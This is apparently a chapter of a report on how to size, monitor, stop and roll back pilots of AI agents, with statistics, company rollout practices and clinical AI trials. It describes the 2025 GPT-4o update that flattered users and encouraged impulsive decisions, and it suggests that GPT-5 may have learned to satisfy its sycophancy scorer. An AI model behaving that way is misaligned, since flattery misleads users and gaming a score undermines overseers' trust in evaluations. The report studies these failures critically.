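Even if the users and the agent stay the same, a safeguard that works in a pilot can fail when it has too many cases to handle. Srivastava demonstrates this with an invented company that uses AI to handle refunds. In the example, 1% of refunds are unsafe, each unsafe refund that gets through costs $200, and the company will accept losses of $300,000 a year. Its staff can review 600 refunds a day, chosen at random if there are more, and they catch 85% of the unsafe ones they review.

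expected yearly loss = refunds per year × share unsafe × share not caught × loss per case

| | Pilot: 300 refunds a day | Expansion: 1,644 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds per year | 109,500 | 600,060 |
| Loss with no review | $219,000 | $1,200,120 |
| Share of unsafe refunds the company must catch | 0% | 75% |
| Share that 600 daily reviews catch | 85% | 31% |
| Loss with review | $32,850 | $827,820 |

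In the pilot, the company would stay within its loss limit even without reviewers. With them, it loses about a ninth of that limit, so the safeguard looks excellent. After the expansion, staff can check only 36% of refunds (600 ÷ 1,644), and 85% of 36% is 31%. The volume has grown 5.5 times, which is within the sixfold cap in Srivastava's prototype. A company that caps growth therefore still needs to calculate how much work its reviewers can do.

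If staff had to approve every refund, the queue would grow by 1,044 a day. The company could raise its capacity to 1,451 reviews a day, or stay below 921 refunds a day. It could also use automated checks that pass suspicious refunds to staff. These would cost about $43,000 a year, compared with $394,000 for the 600 daily reviews, but would leave a loss of $333,033, 11% over the limit. The loss would return to within the limit if the company reduced the volume to 1,400 refunds a day, or if a $100 cap on each refund halved the cost of a mistake.

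The shopping agent has an advantage here because each new user also approves their own orders. Any checks by the company's staff would still face the same limit. The pilot produces 50,000 actions a day. If software flags 1% of actions, staff would have 500 a day to review in the pilot and 500,000 a day at full release.

Very high volume can also affect the shops, causing failures that the pilot was too small to produce. If 100 agents look for the cheapest kettle, the shop sells 100 kettles, but if 100,000 agents find the same offer in one morning, most may get a cancelled order or an unfamiliar substitute.

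### Who to recruit and which results to require

A low overall harm rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose people over 75 will make up 10% of the shopping agent's users and get 5 wrong orders per 100 user-months, while everyone else gets 0.3. A pilot that matched this population would have about 77 wrong orders among 10,000 users. That is below the threshold of 83, so the pilot would pass even though the rate for users over 75 was five times the ceiling.

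If only 2% of the pilot's volunteers were over 75, it would have about 39 wrong orders, and the agent would look twice as safe as it really was. The developer can correct for this by weighting each group's result by its share of the eventual users:

expected rate = sum of (group's share of eventual users × group's rate in the pilot)

This gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.77 wrong orders per 100 user-months. But the correction works only for differences the developer has recorded, and a pilot with 200 older users would give only a rough estimate of their rate.

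Whether to include vulnerable people early is controversial. PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology, held a workshop on autonomous medical AI in November 2025, and participants disagreed about whether to begin with low-risk patients or with high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain. A shopping agent raises the same question. A blind user might benefit from it the most but also have the most trouble noticing that it has chosen the wrong colour. Leaving such people out of the pilot only delays the risk to them until the developer is watching less closely. It seems better to include them with a lower spending limit and someone to phone for help.

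For the shopping agent, the developer could recruit and judge the pilot as follows:

1. Estimate who will use the agent at full release, by age, income, language, disability and how much email they receive.
2. Invite 5,000 people at random from the customer list, and pay them a small amount so that those with little interest in AI also join.
3. Recruit 1,000 more from each of five groups: people over 75, people who use screen readers, people who shop in a second language, people on low incomes, and small traders whose public email addresses attract fraud.
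4. Pay a few dozen others to misuse the agent through test accounts, and leave their results out of the harm rate.
5. Require no more than four wrong orders per 1,000 active user-months in each of the five groups. At a true rate of 1 in 100, a group would have only about a 3% chance of meeting this threshold.
6. Plant 93 wrong orders in each group and allow one miss. By Srivastava's figures, this would show that users catch at least 95% of such orders.
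7. Weight the results to match the users of the next stage, then check that reviewers and support staff can handle its volume.

With this many requirements, a good agent will sometimes fail one by chance. If the true rate of wrong orders is 1 in 400 in every group, the agent has an 89% chance of meeting the threshold in any one group, but only a 56% chance of meeting it in all five. If the agent fails in one group, the developer should therefore extend the pilot for that group, and set the new threshold before collecting more data.

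## Sizing the pilot and deciding in advance what stops it

The gate table sets the shopping agent's pilot at 10,000 users for 28 days. That is enough to measure wrong orders but not misdirected messages or fraud. Before recruiting anyone, the developer can work this out and decide which results would end the pilot early.

### From a tolerable rate to a number of users

By the rule of three, a pilot of this size with no harmful events can't rule out 3 × (10,000,000 ÷ 10,000), or 3,000, over 28 days at full release, if conditions stay the same. Rearranging this gives the size of the smallest useful pilot:

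users needed = 3 × users at full release ÷ highest tolerable number of cases

The ceiling for misdirected messages is 1,000 a month at full release, so the pilot would need 30,000 users and no misdirected messages. The fraud ceiling of 10 a month would require 3 million users, which is too many for a pilot.

This formula applies only to a pilot with no cases. If there is one case in n user-months, the developer has to find the rate p at which one case or none would have only a 5% chance of happening:

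(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no cases and the second is the chance of exactly one. For two cases, the developer adds a third term, n(n − 1)/2 × p² × (1 − p)^(n − 2). The table gives the solutions, and its last column shows how often a good agent, with a true rate of 1 in 40,000, would have no more than the stated number of cases in a pilot of the required size.

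| Cases | Upper bound after 10,000 user-months | Cases this allows at full release | Users needed to show a rate under 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a good agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 per 10,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 4.7 per 10,000 | 4,700 | 47,400 | 67% |
| 2 | 6.3 per 10,000 | 6,300 | 63,000 | 79% |

The smallest pilot is a poor choice because a good agent would fail it more than half the time by bad luck. The shopping agent's next stage has 60,000 users and allows one misdirected message. With 3,000 more users, the developer could allow two, and a good agent's chance of passing would rise from 56% to 79%.

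### When users' results are correlated

These figures assume that harms occur independently, but someone whose delivery address is out of date may get five failed orders in a row. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that treating several cases from one user's session as independent can understate the uncertainty. The design effect used earlier for attack tests corrects for this. It is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of actions per user and ρ is how closely one user's actions resemble each other.

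Each pilot user takes 140 actions. If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 2.39 and the pilot's 1.4 million actions count as about 586,000 independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, they count as 94,000, and if ρ is 1, they count as 10,000, which is the number of users. Counting user-months, as the shopping agent's ceilings do, is safer than counting actions.

Different users can also have the same problem at the same time, for example when a shop redesigns its checkout page. Suppose the 10,000 users are spread evenly over 200 shops, with 50 at each, and ρ within a shop is 0.02. The design effect is 1.98, so they count as about 5,050 independent users. Recruiting more customers of the same shops also raises m, so the pilot can never be equivalent to more than 10,000 independent users (200 ÷ 0.02). To get the equivalent of 30,000, the developer has to add shops.

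Once the pilot is running, the developer can estimate the correlation from its data. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how Uber does this. The company splits users at random into, for example, ten groups and recalculates each measure with one group left out at a time. The more the results vary, the less information the data provide. In hourly checks of a week of real data, ignoring the correlation produced too many false alarms, while this correction kept them below 5%. The method doesn't help with a harm that has not yet occurred, because all ten results would be zero.

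### Growing in steps

Suppose a new version of the agent makes 5 severe errors per 100,000 actions, which is 70 times the ceiling for misdirected messages. In a week, 100 users take 3,500 actions, so the chance of seeing at least one severe error is

1 − (1 − 0.00005)^3,500 = 16%

With 1,000 users, the agent takes 35,000 actions, and the chance of at least one error is 83%. With 10,000 users, an error is almost certain, and the developer should expect 17 or 18 errors.

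A clean week with 100 users is therefore very weak evidence about errors this rare. A week-long pilot of that size is much better at catching common errors, since a fault in 1 of every 1,000 actions would show up 97% of the time. Growing in steps also limits the damage. If the developer goes from 100 users to 1,000 and then 10,000, and stops after any week with a severe error, the agent will make 4.2 severe errors on average, compared with 17.5 if the developer starts with 10,000 users. The fault still has a 15% chance of going unnoticed until the stage with 10,000 users.

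The first human trials of a drug also grow in steps. In a common design for cancer drugs, called "3+3", doctors give a dose to three patients. If none has a serious reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and doctors raise it only if none of them reacts. If two or more patients react, doctors stop raising the dose. This rule catches only very common harms, since a dose that seriously harms 30% of patients has a 49% chance of passing.

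Adding users to an agent mainly increases the number of people at risk. Raising the shopping agent's $50 limit would be more like raising a patient's dose, because it increases the risk to each person. The developer should not do both in one step, because more people would then face a larger possible loss before the developer had tested the higher limit.

Software companies have published their own rollout steps. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's, which include a randomised comparison with the old version at each step. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes LinkedIn's. The table shows both alongside an example from Uber.

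| Company | Steps | Time at each step | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Up to several hundred staff; up to thousands of staff; tens to hundreds of thousands of outside volunteers; the public | Up to a week for staff, then two to four weeks or longer | No serious fault among staff; among volunteers, no harm to key measures and some sign of benefit |
| LinkedIn | 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users | One to seven days, then at least a week at 50% | Estimated risk within a set limit, or no conclusion after seven days |
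| Uber | 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users | One day | No significant decline in key measures |

Xia and colleagues examined staged rollouts at Microsoft Office. In the two staff groups, 35% of rollouts significantly changed a measure the company wanted to protect, such as the crash rate. The change was detectable within three days in 79% of those cases and within seven days in the rest. Among volunteers and the public, about 30% of rollouts still changed such a measure, mostly by less than 10%, so larger groups remained useful for finding smaller effects.

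LinkedIn's rules are a poor model for rolling out an agent. They allow up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one. Xu and colleagues justify this by saying that LinkedIn can identify bad changes quickly. That makes sense for a web page, but an agent may have sent a private letter to a stranger before anyone notices the fault. For severe harms, the developer should allow only a 1% chance of expanding an agent that is too risky. This raises the minimum pilot size for misdirected messages from 30,000 users to about 46,000. If the evidence is still inconclusive after a week, the developer should wait.

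### Why checking every day can mislead

The developer should look at the pilot's data every day, because it may need to act quickly. But ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look. If a test has a 5% chance of a false conclusion, each repeat on the growing data increases the overall chance of error.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, measured for Netflix how often repeated testing produces false alarms. They simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions of a product and ran the tests after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000. Two standard tests wrongly found a difference in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while a test designed for repeated use found none. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that repeating a standard test for long enough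 is certain to produce a false alarm.

When deciding whether to expand a pilot, false reassurance is worse than a false alarm. Suppose the agent misdirects messages at exactly the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 user-months, and the developer plans to expand if 30,000 users go a month without a misdirected message. The agent has a 5% chance of passing. If it fails, the developer might extend the pilot to 47,400 users and allow one misdirected message in total, then, if it fails again, extend to 63,000 users and allow two. Each test is valid by itself, but together they give the agent a 9.4% chance of passing. Further extensions would raise that chance.

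Clinical trials often deal with this through a *group-sequential* design. Researchers decide in advance when they will look at the results and set a stricter threshold for each look, so that the total chance of a false conclusion stays at 5%. The simplest method is to divide the 5% equally among the looks. With three looks, the developer could expand after 41,000 users with no misdirected messages, 60,500 with at most one, or 77,500 with at most two. Other designs use a very strict threshold at first and relax it later, so that only overwhelming evidence ends a trial early.

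Checking results early can require only a slightly larger trial. Berry Consultants' *ICH E20 draft explanations and reactions group sequential designs* gives the example of a 200-patient trial with about an 83% chance of detecting a real effect. Adding six early looks, the first after 100 patients, raises the maximum size only to 220.

*Always-valid* tests let the developer check the results whenever it likes. Many of them keep a running version of the likelihood ratio used earlier for attack tests, where a high value is evidence against the agent. If the agent is acceptable, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check every hour, stop the pilot if the ratio reaches 20, and have at most a 5% chance of stopping an acceptable agent.

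This flexibility usually makes a test slightly less sensitive than one with planned looks. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) compares the methods on 10,000 simulated tests of identical versions. The group-sequential method had a false alarm rate of exactly 5% at its planned end but could not continue past it. The always-valid methods stayed below 5% and had no fixed end. Always-valid methods suit the decision to stop a pilot, since nobody knows when a fault will appear, while planned looks suit the decision to expand.

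### A stopping rule for the shopping agent

For wrong orders, the developer can compare a bad rate of 2 per 100 user-months with the ceiling of 1 per 100. After k wrong orders in n user-months, the likelihood ratio is

ratio = 2^k × e^(−0.01 × n)

Each wrong order doubles the ratio, and every 100 user-months of use divides it by about 2.7. With 10,000 active users, the ratio reaches 20 at these totals:

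| End of day | Stop if total wrong orders reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 7 | 41 |
| 14 | 77 |
| 28 | 149 |

An agent at or below the ceiling has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching this line. An agent with twice the tolerable rate would reach it in about three days on average. If the same fault causes several wrong orders for one user, the developer should count them as a single wrong order to keep the counts roughly independent.

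The full rule would be:

1. Stop the pilot if wrong orders reach the line at any daily check.
2. Stop all payments after one confirmed payment to a fraudster. An agent at the fraud ceiling would have only a 1% chance of making one during the pilot.
3. After one misdirected message, block all outgoing messages until the developer has found and fixed the cause. After a second, end the pilot. A good agent, with a quarter of the tolerable rate, has about a 3% chance of sending two.
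4. Pause the pilot if more than 1% of actions lack a complete record, because a low count of harms would then mean little.

The list of measures that can stop the pilot should stay short, since each extra measure can cause a false alarm. LinkedIn tracks more than 100 measures for most experiments. For the less important measures, it requires stronger evidence as the number it checks increases.

A pilot can fail its gate without reaching the stopping line. The gate allows at most 83 wrong orders, so a pilot that ends with 100 would run to completion but would not permit expansion. After an inconclusive result, Lonkar would keep the existing version in use and let the developer collect more data only if they had planned to or had used a method valid for repeated looks. The gate allows no misdirected messages, so a single one fails it immediately, and the developer has to start a new 28-day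 count after the repair.

### Who can stop the pilot

In many drug trials, a *data monitoring committee* of experts reviews the results as they come in. CTTI (2025), a US initiative to improve clinical trials, distinguishes external committees, which are independent of the trial's sponsor, from internal ones. The committee is advisory and "recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, modify, or stop" a trial, according to the US Food and Drug Administration, quoted in RAPS's *FDA issues new draft guidance on data monitoring committees*.

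A committee that meets monthly would be too slow to stop an agent, which can repeat a mistake thousands of times in an hour. *Statement 36* of an Australian government standard for AI systems recommends automatic rollback for critical failures defined in advance, and having people decide how to handle other failures. Microsoft also lets its teams set a rollout to shut down automatically if it does extreme harm.

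For the shopping agent, software should enforce the numerical limits, and an on-duty safety officer who does not report to the product lead should be able to stop the pilot without asking anyone. Restarting it should take longer, because a mistaken restart could harm more users, while a mistaken stop usually delays the pilot by a few days. An independent committee would review the evidence and advise the release committee, which would decide whether to restart and would publish its reasons within the company if it went against the advice.

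### What rollback can't undo

A *canary release* gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. In Lonkar's framework for agents that modify their own prompts, memory or tools, a new version enters the canary stage only after it has passed its offline tests. The developer can limit who uses it, which tools and data it can reach, how many tool calls it makes and how much it spends. The agent must not modify itself during this stage, because users would then have a version that had not passed the tests. Lonkar has not tried the framework on a real agent, but this rule follows from the purpose of testing.

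If the canary fails, the developer rolls back to the previous version. This prevents further harm from the new version, but it does not recall emails the agent has already sent or recover money it has spent. The damage depends on how many people had the new version and how long the fault went unnoticed. Suppose an update makes one in every 1,000 actions harmful, nobody notices for six hours, and the agent takes an average of 1.25 actions per user in that time. With 10,000 users, it would take about 12 harmful actions, and with 10 million, about 12,500.

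Lindon and colleagues report that the sequential tests at Netflix detected one real fault after 11 seconds and another after 65 seconds. The previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes. But these faults stopped or delayed video playback, which Netflix's logs recorded immediately. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, the logs show a successful purchase, and the mistake goes unnoticed until the customer opens the box.

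The developer therefore needs a remedy, which Lonkar calls a compensating action, for each kind of action. It could cancel orders before the shop sends them, refund mistaken payments, and hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that they can be cancelled if the pilot is stopped. A medical letter has no such remedy once it is sent, so the developer should keep requiring a person's approval before sending one or block the action entirely.

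The rollback itself can fail. The old version may not be able to read the new version's memory, or it may pay for an order twice because it has no record that the new version already paid. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* warns that teams who never rehearse a rollback may discover during an incident that they lack the necessary permissions or that their prompts and tools no longer match. The shopping agent's developer should rehearse a rollback during the staff stage, with some orders half finished.

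### Harms that need time

Adding users doesn't help detect a harm that takes longer to appear than the pilot lasts. Suppose the agent signs people up for free trials that turn into paid subscriptions after 30 days. A 28-day pilot would record no unwanted charges, whether it had 10,000 users or 10 million.

A shorter delay hides only some of the harm. If a misdirected message usually comes to light 14 days after the agent sends it, then on day 28 the developer can judge only the messages from the first half of the pilot. Its evidence is worth

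usable user-months = total user-months × share of harms that would have appeared by now

or 5,000 user-months instead of 10,000. The upper bound after a clean pilot doubles, from 3 to 6 per 10,000. Waiting another 14 days before making the decision would bring it back to 3, with no need for more users.

For effects that appear at once, adding users improves precision more than adding time. Xu and colleagues found that giving a feature to 10% of users for one week produced more precise results than giving it to 5% for two. At Microsoft, extending a staff test from one week to two brought in only about 20% more users. LinkedIn's experimenters sometimes withhold a feature from a small group for over a month to see whether its effect lasts, but in most cases they learn nothing from the test. Xu and colleagues recommend such tests only when they have a clear question to answer.

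An agent can also fail silently when an early bad decision has consequences that appear only many steps later, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026). The paper bases its approach to testing on complete records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results. With such records, the shopping agent's developer could trace an unwanted charge in December to a free trial in October and count it against the version that made the mistake.

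Before the pilot starts, the developer should list the delayed harms it expects and when each would become visible. For example, it could ask pilot users to check their bank statements for unwanted subscriptions on days 35 and 65. In the meantime, it could release the agent to the next group of users for buying shoes and groceries, with free trials switched off.

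## Comparing pilot users with people who do not have the agent

A pilot's logs show how often the agent bought the wrong thing, but not how often the same people would have done so themselves, or whether they would have spent less time shopping even without the agent.

Suppose the shopping agent's pilot users spend five hours on shopping in the month before the pilot and four hours during it. The agent may have saved them an hour, or they may have shopped less because the pilot ran in January, when most people do. Comparing them with other customers can also mislead, because people who volunteer for a shopping agent may be unusually busy or unusually good at finding things online. Harms are hard to interpret for the same reason. If pilot users return more goods than other customers, the agent may be choosing badly, or it may have attracted people who already returned a lot.

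In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues distinguish monitoring a medical AI tool from research that estimates the tool's effects. Monitoring is enough to count an agent's own mistakes, but a developer that wants to claim a benefit needs to compare pilot users with people who do not have the agent.

### From before-and-after comparisons to drawing lots

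The simplest design compares the same people before and after they get the agent. It works badly when the outcome fluctuates for other reasons, as AI misbehaviour does. Williams and colleagues found that, at the median, rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI updated its instructions to the models during those deployments, which may account for some of the variation. Anyone comparing the week before a release with the week after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the release.

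A matched comparison costs a little more. The developer pairs each pilot user with a customer of similar age, income and past spending who doesn't have the agent, then calculates

effect = change among pilot users − change among matched customers

If shopping time fell by an hour among pilot users and by 36 minutes among the matched customers, the estimated saving is 24 minutes. This subtraction removes the January effect, but not differences that the developer has no record of. For example, somebody who signed up because they had just started a demanding job would have cut down on shopping even without the agent.

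Choosing at random who gets the agent deals with both problems. In a *randomised holdout*, the developer recruits 20,000 willing people, gives the agent to a random half and asks the others to wait. The extra 10,000 people who wait face no risk from the agent. The developer should assign people to the two groups only after they have agreed to take part, so that both groups are equally keen. It should also compare everyone offered the agent, including people who never used it, with everyone who had to wait, because the active users are a self-selected group.

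With n people in each half, the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2/n)

If monthly shopping time has a standard deviation of four hours, the margin is about 7 minutes. Suppose the agent saves active users an hour, but only 15% of people use it, the same share that used the University of Maryland's AI tutor. The average saving is then 9 minutes, and the pilot has about a 75% chance of detecting it.

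A holdout is much less useful for rare harms. If 1 in 1,000 customers loses money to online fraud each month without an agent, and the agent adds 1 in 10,000, the half with the agent would have about 11 victims and the half without it about 10. That difference would be indistinguishable from chance, even though the added risk is 100 times the shopping agent's fraud ceiling. The developer therefore has to investigate each fraud to determine whether the agent caused it.

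Sometimes the people with the agent affect the people without it. If half an office has an agent that books meetings, the other half will receive its invitations. Researchers then randomise whole offices or clinics, which requires more people because colleagues' results resemble each other. With 200 offices of 50 people and a correlation of 0.05 within each office, the design effect is 3.45, so 10,000 staff give about as much precision as 2,900 randomised individually.

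### A staged rollout in random order

In a *stepped-wedge* design, every group eventually gets the agent, and a random draw decides the order. The table shows an invented example in which the agent saves exactly one hour a month. The figures are hours spent shopping, and bold marks the months when a group has the agent.

| Group | September | October | November | December | January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
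| A | 5 | **4** | **5** | **7** | **3** |
| B | 5 | 5 | **5** | **7** | **3** |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 | **7** | **3** |
| D | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | **3** |

A before-and-after comparison would give a saving of 15 minutes for group A and three hours for group D, because Christmas fell after one group's start and before the other's. But in each month from October to December, the groups with the agent spend exactly one hour less than the groups without it. Statisticians combine all the months in a model such as

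hours = group's usual level + month's level + effect × (1 with the agent, 0 without)

This design suits a staged rollout because the developer is going to make some people wait anyway, so it only has to choose the order at random. OpenAI released dots to different groups at different times, but the order wasn't random because Pro subscribers came first. Comparing them with Plus subscribers in October would have meant comparing people on an expensive plan with people on a cheap one. If OpenAI had chosen Plus subscribers at random for the November test, those not chosen would have been a fair comparison group until 2 December.

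The groups don't have to be the same size. The shopping agent's developer could randomly assign its customers to successive releases of 10,000, 60,000, 360,000 and so on, and use those still waiting as the comparison group. Random assignment determines the order in which customers get the agent but not the dates, so a failed gate still delays the next group. Once everyone has the agent, no comparison group remains, so the developer might ask a few thousand volunteers to wait several months longer.

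Three things can spoil the results:

- **Time trends.** The model assumes that each month affects every group alike. That is roughly true of large groups of randomly chosen customers, but not of four offices, one of which belongs to a toy shop.
- **Updates.** If the developer replaces the agent's model in January, group D never uses the old version, and its results mix the effect of the agent with the effect of the update. Fosset and colleagues consider conventional trials too rigid for tools that keep changing. A developer can at least give each update to all current users on the same day and estimate the effect separately before and after it.
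- **Contact between groups.** People in group A may tell friends in group D about cheaper shops the agent found, which makes the agent look less useful than it is. Assigning whole households together prevents some of this.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has run two randomized tests of an AI assistant called AI Consult. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician makes every decision, so AI Consult is an adviser rather than an agent.

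From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper's table add up to 39,579. Doctors who didn't know about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits.

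| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period | Visits per error avoided, main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 14 |

Korom and colleagues attribute much of the improvement after the first month to what they call active deployment. Penda also ran the tool silently for the clinicians without it, to see which alerts they would have received. At first, clinicians in both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, so those who could see the alerts often ignored them. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about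 40% among those without it.

Coaching probably helped, but we can't tell from the study how much. Penda also made the tool faster and rewrote its instructions during the first month, so the update problem applies here too. Access to the tool was randomized, but the start of coaching wasn't, so the comparison between the two periods is only a before-and-after one. By a rough calculation from the paper's margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap in treatment errors as large as the one observed about 7% of the time.

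OpenAI paid for this study and helped analyse it. A second trial, with funding from the Gates Foundation, tested whether patients did better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on 9,691 patients who saw 103 randomly assigned clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as coming back with the same symptoms or needing emergency care.

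The study provides weak evidence that the tool helped. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the study estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 45% cut to an 8% increase. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups of patients were spread so unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585.

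The trial is also weak evidence that the tool has no benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They report that detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. It also began four days after that rollout ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already used AI Consult and learned from it. A settings error briefly gave the tool to other clinicians in that group.

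One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her pick up signs of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. The tool may well have helped that child, but people rarely tell reporters about visits in which an alert made no difference or wasted time. A trial includes those visits too.

### When a good score is not a good result

Both Penda studies found better clinical notes, but neither found a significant improvement in patients' health. In the second trial, the odds that an expert panel approved the treatment plan in the notes were 71% higher when the clinician had the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) bases its headline on the results from the notes and reports the patient results further down. It is a news item from a research centre that supports three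 of the trial's authors.

Medical researchers call a measure like this a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick or convenient measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with more of these heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo. Both drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial in 1989.

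Clinicians' notes are a risky surrogate for quality of care when evaluating AI Consult, because the tool reads the notes and prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the first study, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. Some of the measured improvement in history-taking may therefore have come from clinicians writing down more of what patients told them.

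Patients' behavior can be just as misleading. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A clinic that judged its care by this measure would wrongly conclude that prescribing more unnecessary antibiotics would improve it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with user approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was that the company had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

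The company's *offline evaluations* of the update, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, had generally looked good. The company had also run an *A/B test*, or randomised comparison, in which the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users were also more likely to come back to it each day.

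Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI maintains that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI released the update because its numbers were favourable and the testers had only an impression to set against them, since the release checks included no test for sycophancy.

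Users complained at once. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. The restoration took about 24 hours.

Random assignment didn't prevent the problem here, because the A/B test correctly found that people liked the new version more, but that was the wrong thing to measure. The test also compared the update only with earlier versions of ChatGPT, so it couldn't reveal a fault that the versions shared. Altman later wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the version OpenAI had just restored. A developer should therefore compare pilot users with people who have no agent, as well as with people who have the old version.

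OpenAI has since promised to block a release over problems such as deception or sycophancy even when A/B results look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It added sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a thumbs-up, but it still measures approval, so it can favor flattery that some people will enjoy for years.

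Measuring sycophancy directly is more promising. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on an offline test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These percentages are relative reductions, so they don't show how common such replies still were. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to lower a sycophancy score. If the same scorer produced the later results, GPT-5 may have learned to write replies that the scorer rates well, much as GPT-4o had learned to write replies that users liked.

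In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. Its analysis of conversations, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report, found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Without a comparison group, that figure can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, because some people have these illnesses whether or not they use a chatbot.

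Ratings, daily use and the share of orders that users approve can all mislead as surrogate measures of the shopping agent's benefit. People may open the agent every day because they have to correct it, and they may approve every order because they have stopped reading them. Before the pilot, the developer should choose its main measure of benefit, such as the total time people spend on shopping, including returns and complaints. It should also measure total spending in both groups, since an agent that makes buying effortless may lead people to buy things they later regret.

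### Whether it is fair to make people wait

One objection to comparison groups is that they deprive people of something useful. In the first Penda study, for example, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart saw a clinician who didn't have AI Consult, and later died. The tool was running silently and had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see.

The usual defence of randomised trials is *equipoise*, meaning that experts are uncertain which group will do better. Penda had good grounds for uncertainty. An infant in the AI group also died after several red alerts, which the clinician may not have seen, and the later trial still couldn't establish that the tool helped patients. But equipoise concerns a tool's average effect, so it is a much weaker reason to ignore a warning about a particular person. A study that runs a tool silently could have a doctor outside the treating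 team check the most serious hidden alerts as they appear. This seems worth doing even though it would slightly weaken the comparison.

A developer that lacks the computing power to serve everyone at once, like OpenAI with dots, may have a good reason to assign access by lottery. This reason holds even if the developer is already sure its agent helps and so can't appeal to equipoise (uncertainty about whether the agent helps). A lottery among those who want the agent is arguably fairer than giving it first to those who pay the most.

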